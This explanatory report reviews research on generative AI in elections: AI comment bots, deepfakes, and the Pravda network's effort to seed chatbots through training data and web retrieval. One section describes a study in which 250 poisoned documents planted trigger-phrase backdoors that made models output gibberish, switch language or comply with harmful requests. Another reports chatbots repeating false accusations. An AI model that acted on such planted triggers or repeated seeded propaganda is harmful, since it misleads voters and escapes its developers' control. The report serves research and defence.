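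AI had a larger role in the comment sections of Armenian Telegram channels. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia's electoral information space* (2026) identified 104 bots that left 13,226 comments in the months before the June vote. Nearly every comment was unique and showed signs of AI generation, and the bots wrote in Armenian or Russian to match the post. Investigators used to find bots by looking for copied text, but here they looked mainly at behaviour, such as commenting almost every day across many channels and constantly mentioning one politician or party. They then reviewed each account by hand and removed any that seemed to be having real discussions.

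The bots wrote less than 2 per cent of the comments in the sample. Their comments received 14,617 reactions, of which more than a third were negative. The positive reactions were concentrated in channels that already shared the bots' views, so the lab judged that the bots reinforced existing opinions more than they persuaded anyone. It attributed the bots to Russia, pointing to similar networks in occupied Ukraine and Moldova, but presented no direct evidence of who ran them.

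A different Russian-aligned operation, Overload, was responsible for the celebrity deepfakes. Bodnar and Simona N. found about two dozen videos that combined real footage of celebrities with apparently AI-generated voices disparaging Pashinyan. The operation uses bots to inflate its engagement, so its public engagement counts are a poor measure of reach.

### Unknown sponsors, and the lab's interference tracker

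In several cases the lab could see who would benefit from a campaign but not who paid for it. During Kenya's protests against a finance bill in 2024, a network of X accounts attacked the protesters and praised President William Ruto. The accounts shared images of protesters with Russian flags and AI-generated pictures of same-sex couples kissing at the protests. DFRLab's *AI tools used in Kenya to discredit protesters and allege Russian connections* (2024) found that the campaign appeared to involve a marketing firm that employs influencers, but this does not show who hired the firm. The government is an obvious suspect, but a party ally or a businessman could also have paid for the posts.

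The fake Moldovan profiles with DALL-E 2 portraits were also part of a campaign whose sponsor is unproven. It was an advertising campaign, and Russia or the party the profiles promoted may plausibly have sponsored it. In West Africa, TikTok accounts put AI-generated narration over footage stolen from local media and the Russian broadcaster RT. Ten of them posted nearly identical videos promoting Vladimir Putin, according to DFRLab's *TikTok accounts target West Africa with AI-generated content promoting Putin* (2024). The repetition suggests coordination, but Putin's admirers or people seeking views could also have copied the videos.

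DFRLab (2024) grades such claims in its 2024 Foreign Interference Attribution Tracker, which launched two weeks before the US presidential election with more than 40 allegations of foreign interference. Each allegation receives up to 18 points for credibility, objectivity, evidence and transparency. The tracker separately uses a six-step Breakout Scale to grade how far the operation spread, from a single community on one platform to a policy response or a call for violence. The Tibetan campaign would be in category two because it used several platforms but barely spread beyond its own accounts on any of them.

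The tracker offers little evidence about AI. About half of the initial cases involved sockpuppets, but the lab's opening observations do not mention AI, and neither scoring system includes it. In a separate report that month, OpenAI said it had disrupted several election-related campaigns that used its tools, and their impact appeared modest, according to Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024). The case that spread most widely was a hoax that only appeared to use OpenAI's services.

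### The Pravda network and two routes into chatbots

The Pravda network may be aimed at language models as well as people. It consists of hundreds of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material from Russian media, social networks and Telegram, mostly by machine translation. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* ties it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. The lab believes the network is almost certainly meant to shape language models' answers. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, calls this tactic LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk so that language models learn it in training or retrieve it when answering.

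Retrieval happens when someone asks a question. The chatbot searches the web and uses text from some of the pages it finds to write an answer. If one of those pages is from the Pravda network, its claims can appear in the answer within hours of publication. The chatbot's developer can prevent this by excluding the network's domains from the search.

Training happens months or years earlier. The developer collects a very large amount of text and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. What the model learns from a page is spread across those weights, so blocking the website later does not remove it.

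In March 2025 DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, written with the Finnish company CheckFirst, reported 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of the links, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. The researchers worried that models would learn from these pages, since developers commonly train on Wikipedia. However, a link does not copy the linked article into Wikipedia, and the study did not trace any chatbot's answer back to one of these links.

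The researchers also ran what they called a simple test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. None of the chatbots warned users about Pravda sites or refused to direct them there, even though some of the sources the chatbots cited described the network as an influence operation. The chatbots were displaying current web pages, so the test is evidence about retrieval. The researchers did not report how many questions they asked or a failure rate.

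NewsGuard reported that month that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's claims a third of the time, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The chatbots were tested on claims the network was promoting, and the rate for everyday questions would be much lower. UTS (2025), an article by a University of Technology Sydney researcher who was suspicious of NewsGuard's finding, quotes a much larger claim from John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff who runs CopyCop. He said his websites had "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence". No test supports that, and Dougan has good reason to exaggerate.

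Researchers in a German study asked five AI systems 675 questions on five topics, and their results suggest a narrower problem. EU DisinfoLab reports that Claude cited Pravda domains several times. ChatGPT and Perplexity relied mainly on journalism. Retrieval failures have continued, however. In July 2026, Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported for Euronews that Gemini and other chatbots had cited an outlet under EU sanctions.

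### What the Common Crawl audit found

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, examined propaganda in AI training data. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. They also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, had memorised any propaganda in the archive. A base model has not yet been trained to hold conversations, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and compared its continuation with the original. A long word-for-word match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data, because the model is very unlikely to produce one by chance.

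| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by Llama? |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost verbatim |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese PR firms | Empty pages, because the crawler does not run JavaScript | No |
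| Press release by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN | Readable text | Almost verbatim |
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages in November 2024, roughly 40,000 a year later | Not properly testable |

The lab acknowledges that it could not properly test the Pravda site because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the network's articles were published. It also says that "LLM training data has already been compromised" and that the Pravda material will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses".

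The audit proves that public training archives contain state propaganda, which justifies the word "compromised" if that is what it means. It also shows that one model memorised an RT article and a Chinese press release. The model may have learned these texts from pages other than those the lab found, since RT's articles are often republished and the press release also ran on PR Newswire. But the audit provides no evidence that Pravda material has changed any model's answers.

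A model can also memorise an article without presenting its claims as true. A model trained on RT's article and on articles debunking the biolabs story may be able to recite RT's article and still generate an answer saying that the story is false. The lab did not ask a chatbot about biolabs, so it did not test this. Llama's failure to recite Reliable Russian News is equally hard to interpret. The lab is right to conclude that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model learns from it, since developers filter the archive. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, so Llama may have been trained on the site even though it could not recite it.

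The growth from 37 pages to 40,000 is small relative to Common Crawl, which has around two billion pages in a single monthly release. Even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up one page in 50,000. The lab makes a stronger argument about subjects that few others write about and languages with less training data, where a small amount of propaganda could be a large share of the text used to train a model.

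### The 250-document study

The lab cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute to show that a small amount of material can be enough. It says the research found that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large and highly capable models. The experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured something more specific.

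The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To the training text they added documents that each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. One hundred documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. In a second experiment the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and in a third it made a model comply with harmful requests.

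None of this measured whether a model comes to state false claims as true. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns no other response to it, whereas a Pravda article on the war in Ukraine competes with a vast amount of other writing on the war. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, which is not "very large" by the standards of the lab's own audit, since Llama 3.1 405B has about 30 times as many.

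In the study, the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data, so a share as small as one page in 50,000 does not by itself show that the pages are harmless. The language-switching effect slowly weakened when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, which counts against the lab's statement that only a full retraining can repair a poisoned model.

### The Talarico video

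On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video in which a man presented as a former student, Zyon Lewis, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated. The real Lewis said he was not the man in it, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) reports that it was one of several videos, probably from Russia, that misused real people's names and photographs to attack two Democratic Senate candidates.

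The video had more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account. The next morning NewsGuard asked AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and the sources that AI Overview cited did not mention it. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the case in *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

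Companies do not retrain their models overnight, so the claim almost certainly reached the chatbots through retrieval. Brandt attributes the failure to a data void, a subject on which reliable information does not yet exist. When the accusation first appeared, nobody had published a rebuttal for the chatbots to find. She adds that Storm-1516 may have benefited by accident rather than by targeting language models, and cites a 2025 study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. If that is right, a new false story can reach chatbots without LLM grooming as long as nobody has rebutted it. Blocking the Pravda domains would not have stopped this claim, which began on an X account. The 850,000 views do not include people who heard the claim from a chatbot, and NewsGuard's test could not measure how many did.

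## The lab's assessment of AI's impact, and its recommendations

Talarico won his Senate race two weeks after the false video appeared. The result fits a judgement the lab published before the previous US election. In *Apocalypse later?*, Jackson and Conroy (2024) argued that generative AI threatened elections more like a cancer than a heart attack. They expected it to make existing problems cheaper to create and more common, and to wear away public trust over time.

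### How the lab gathered expert opinion

The lab first interviewed nine people from philanthropy, technology, academia, advocacy groups and political campaigns. It then surveyed a wider group about hypothetical scenarios, such as text messages that use AI to discourage people from voting. Respondents rated how likely each scenario was and how much damage it could do. On 31 January 2024 many of them discussed the scenarios in focus groups, on condition that nobody would be named.

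Jackson and Conroy combined all this with published research in a risk chart. No threat on the chart was both highly likely and highly damaging. Several were highly likely but only moderately damaging, including AI-written clickbait propaganda, a deepfake released shortly before the vote, and fabricated evidence of election fraud.

Political violence doesn't fit this result well. Most respondents thought election violence caused partly by AI-borne disinformation was likely, and the article describes its possible impact as catastrophic. Jackson and Conroy point out that Americans don't need AI to start election violence. That is a good reason to blame AI less, but it doesn't make the scenario less likely or less harmful. The chart therefore seems to depend partly on the writers' judgement.

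The article is most useful for its reasoning, because its method records what experts expected and cannot measure any effect on voters. It gives no sample size for the survey, so readers cannot tell how many people "most respondents" refers to. Specialists also tend to read the same research and news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Why cheaper fakes may not change votes

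The main reason to doubt AI's impact was distribution. AI can write a million text messages cheaply, but campaigns still have to get voters to read them. Mass texting seemed to work well in 2020, but by 2024 so many campaigns used it that people treated the messages as spam. Most people also hang up on automated calls. One interviewee said, "Unless AI can pretend to be your brother, the call doesn't matter." But the article also notes that a few minutes of recordings are enough to clone a voice, which makes this less reassuring.

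Some participants thought an emergency would be different. Reliable news takes time to produce, so only rumours are available in the first hours, and AI lets people produce more of them.

Messages that reach voters may still not persuade them. Studies of microtargeting, or tailoring messages to narrow groups, have had mixed results. In another study, headlines written by GPT-3 did slightly worse than human ones until people lightly edited them, but GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is a poor guide to current models. Even small effects could matter in a close race, and one interviewee expected "a stadium full of people" to decide the US election.

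Participants thought local races were more exposed, because national media would quickly debunk a fake of a presidential candidate, but many American towns have lost their newspapers. The lab's Brazilian study cannot test this, because Brazil was holding only local elections.

AI-generated sexual images are a particular risk for women running for office. Cara Hunter, a member of Northern Ireland's legislature, was targeted with them during her 2022 campaign. Women running in Bangladesh's 2024 election faced similar images, as did five women whom DFRLab identified in Brazil. Such images can humiliate a candidate or discourage other women from running even if they change no votes, so a study of votes alone would miss much of the harm.

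### Lost trust, and the attempt on Trump's life

The experts agreed most widely about the loss of trust. If finding out what is true takes too much work, people may stop trying and disbelieve accurate reports too. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a crowd waiting at her plane. Thousands of people had seen the crowd, and journalists had photographed it. Jackson and Conroy distinguish this from the usual liar's dividend, because Trump was denying his opponent's popularity rather than trying to escape blame. The episode shows how easily a politician can make such a claim, but not how many people believed it.

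DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) collected examples of confusion after a gunman tried to kill Trump on 13 July 2024. Someone altered an Associated Press photograph so that the Secret Service agents around Trump appeared to smile, and users on X took the smiles as a sign that the attack was staged. A search found 5,340 posts containing "Secret Service" and "smiling" in a month, with 1.94 million views.

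That total is a poor measure of how many people the fake misled. The search would also have found posts debunking it, and a second burst of posts probably followed news that Meta had mistakenly applied its fact-check to the genuine photograph. It is also unclear whether the picture involved generative AI. A detection tool found substantial evidence of manipulation but could not distinguish AI from ordinary editing.

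Chatbots had a clearer role. One user reported asking Grok about the odds that the gunman had also appeared in a video by the investment company BlackRock. Grok apparently replied that the chances of a coincidence were extremely low, and the user declared the attack "an inside job" in a post with more than 428,000 views. Other users shared a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot found no news of the attack, and accused the company of censorship. In both cases, the evidence is the users' own account of the conversation. Scammers also used a synthetic version of Elon Musk's voice in fake Tesla livestreams about the shooting to collect cryptocurrency.

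Some people also mistook real material for fakes. Users speculated that a leaked call between Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr was a deepfake, and one dismissed a local television report about Trump signs at the gunman's home. DFRLab argues that such cases add up to wider mistrust, but it quotes only a few accounts and did not measure trust.

Axios' *The AI-generated disinformation dystopia that wasn't* (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion from the same events. Reuters, the BBC and others quickly debunked the smiling agents, and fact-checkers needed only standard methods such as reverse image search. Most falsehoods that spread during breaking news still relied on misleading context, such as a wrong caption on a real photograph.

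### The case for a small effect, and the best evidence against it

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated generative AI's influence on the results. They argue first that voters are hard to persuade by any means. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or opinions of the candidates. An eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only a slight effect on turnout.

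If professional campaigns with large budgets barely influence voters, a cheap fake is unlikely to do much better. This argument is strong for ads and images that people scroll past, but it depends on AI content working like older content, which the experiments on those campaigns did not test.

The Munich Security Conference also found that AI tactics were less common and less effective than expected up to September 2024. Perhaps its most concerning case was a fake recording from Slovakia in 2023, in which the leader of the Progressive Slovakia party appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The party unexpectedly lost days later, so the recording may have affected the result, but the party could have lost for many other reasons.

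Better evidence against Simon and Altay's argument comes from experiments that Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025. They had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a language model that argued for one of the leading candidates. In the US experiment, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a video ad. A chatbot, unlike an ad, can answer each voter's objections. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points.

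These people had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a campaign cannot easily get its opponent's supporters to talk to its chatbot. But many voters already ask commercial chatbots about politics, so those chatbots can reach them more easily. The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) describes chatbots that still ranked Brazil's presidential candidates despite the new ban. They placed Lula between second and fifth, and put Flávio Bolsonaro last or left him out. It is unknown whether this changed anyone's vote.

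### The 2026 midterms

AI content increased on a large scale, as predicted. In Brazil, fact-checkers at Lupa found that AI-made fakes increased by 308 per cent between 2024 and 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). In the United States, the growth came largely from paid advertising.

By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October, the project had counted 220 ads and $137 million in spending, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives a post-election total more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure and attributes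 90 per cent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

The multiple is huge mainly because the starting point was tiny. It implies that campaigns spent only about $60,000 on such ads in 2024. The $187 million is little more than 1 per cent of total spending on the 2024 US elections, which Simon and Altay put at more than $15 billion.

In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) concluded for NPR that the ads had failed. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates, and the Republicans suffered heavy losses. But election results alone cannot establish that the ads had no effect, because voters had many other reasons for their choices and a half-point gain from an ad would not show in a large defeat. In *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, Bode and Groome (2026) report on a meeting of researchers just before the vote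 and say that fundamental questions about AI's effectiveness remain open.

The lab's central judgement from 2024 still looks right, because nobody has shown that AI decided a major election. Its reasoning about distribution now looks weaker, because campaigns can buy an audience for AI-made ads and other operators can deceive editors into providing one. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets, as Ahmed describes.

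Targeting may also improve. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data collected during the midterms will help direct future ads to very specific audiences. Results on microtargeting are mixed, so this may matter less than the companies selling microtargeting suggest. Some evidence about chatbots is reassuring. In the Brennan Center's tests, they consistently resisted familiar falsehoods, such as claims of rigged voting machines, though the Talarico case shows that they don't always resist new accusations.

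The forecast about trust is the hardest to check. In September 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts were still worried that voters would begin to doubt what was real. Two years of repeating this worry do not show that it is correct, and Jackson and Conroy acknowledge that Americans' trust in their elections was already in trouble before ChatGPT existed.

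### Informing voters and sharing warnings

Jackson and Conroy want officials and journalists to inform the public without frightening it. People who hear that fakes are unstoppable may stop trying to find out what is true, which is the harm the warnings are meant to prevent. The article recommends teaching people to check a claim against trustworthy sources instead of examining the picture. This is still good advice because it does not depend on spotting flaws that newer models remove.

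Officials can also prepare voters for predictable rumours. In 2020 the advocacy group Common Cause told people that "election night is not results night", so that a slow count would look less like fraud. The article suggests spreading such messages through teachers, clergy and sports coaches, whom local people already trust. DFRLab proposed tip lines for private messaging apps, which researchers can barely search, so that users could send suspicious material to fact-checkers. Lupa already had one on WhatsApp.

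Jackson and Conroy propose a standard for verifying authentic messages from official bodies, to counter forged notices from election offices. Verifying a limited number of election offices is much easier than labeling everything AI produces, but forgers could imitate the verification mark, and voters would have to know what it means. In 2024, OpenAI took a related step by having ChatGPT direct users with questions about voting procedures to CanIVote.org.

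The article also calls for shared industry reporting, because an operation often uses several platforms and each company sees only part of it. Participants wanted something like the system for child sexual abuse material, in which companies share digital fingerprints of known images so that others can find copies. The comparison is imperfect because abuse images are illegal whoever posts them, while the same political deepfake may be satire in one post and deception in another. Companies would therefore have to share information about context as well as the files.

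Cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry seems to have weakened ahead of the midterms, according to sources cited in DiMolfetta (2026), *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. Research presented at the meeting that Bode and Groome describe found that election officials needed more money, expertise and coordination with AI companies.

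### Changes to the law

Jackson and Conroy generally prefer laws against harmful conduct to laws against a particular technology. When robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the 2024 primary, investigators could use older laws on robocalls and voter suppression. Jackson and Conroy propose a federal law against voter suppression and deceptive election practices, to improve on the existing mix of state laws. It would apply equally whether a person or a model wrote the message.

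Brazil's experience partly supports this approach. Judges there had to decide whether a crude clown montage was a deepfake, which would not matter under a law against deceiving voters. But prosecutors would have to prove deception under such a law, and Brazil's outright ban doesn't require that.

Undisclosed AI in political advertising is a separate problem, because a lawful ad can still leave viewers unsure whether they are watching a real event. Jackson and Conroy ask regulators to decide which advertisers, tools and uses should require disclosure, and to write rules that courts would accept under the First Amendment's free speech protections. Some US states have adopted disclosure laws, but many AI ads in 2026 had no AI disclosure, according to *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million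 on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the share of AI campaign videos without a disclosure at more than 70 per cent. Many of those videos may have been legal, because the rules differ between states.

The article also recommends that regulators make platforms give researchers the data they need to check whether advertisers and platforms follow the rules. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to analyse its platforms, and replaced it with a library that DFRLab found harder to search. Better access could help the lab answer its own open questions, such as how many people saw the AI-made videos on a channel that also has older ones.

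The article recommends that legislators prioritise threats against women and marginalised groups, including sexual deepfakes and voter suppression. The United States has since addressed sexual deepfakes in the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

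### Labels, and what people infer without them

After its search for Brazilian deepfakes, DFRLab proposed that platforms should require users to label AI content and should let researchers search for the labels. None of the platforms it examined offered such a search in 2024. The lab suggested that the electoral court could add these duties to its agreements with the companies. The agreement with Meta at the time did not oblige the company to go beyond its existing policies when the court complained. Searchable labels would mainly help researchers study campaigns that follow the rules.

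The main objection to labels is that they may change how people see unlabelled content. Someone used to seeing AI content labelled may assume that an unlabelled video is real, which Jackson and Conroy call the "implied truth effect". That assumption would often have misled American voters in the midterms, when most AI campaign videos had no disclosure. People may also assume that an unmarked photograph is fake if genuine ones usually carry a mark of authenticity. Jackson and Conroy still support labels, but want companies to measure the effects of labelling too much or too little.

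California, the European Union and Brazil have adopted labelling rules anyway. The Rio Times reported that experts praised Brazil's March 2026 update but warned of gaps in its coverage of AI developers, penalties and private messaging.

### Recommendation systems and training data

In its study of AI-made war coverage on YouTube, DFRLab pointed to existing duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate, and Articles 27 and 38 cover recommendation systems. DFRLab wrote that the channels could trigger these duties, but did not establish that YouTube had broken them. Regulating recommendations makes sense if distribution is what limits these channels, because a cheaply made video earns its maker little unless YouTube shows it to people.

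In response to the Pravda network, DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out propaganda before developers train models on the data. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would benefit most, because the lab expects them to rely more on public archives and filter them less carefully. Large companies' filters are imperfect too, since Meta's Llama could recite phone numbers and addresses from announcements by PR firms linked to Glassbridge.

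Removing known propaganda sites takes so little effort that it is worthwhile even without proof that they have changed a model's answers. Filtering the copy used for training would be better than deleting the pages from the archive, where researchers may need them. But a list of sites would miss copies published elsewhere, and developers would need separate safeguards for chatbots that search the live web.
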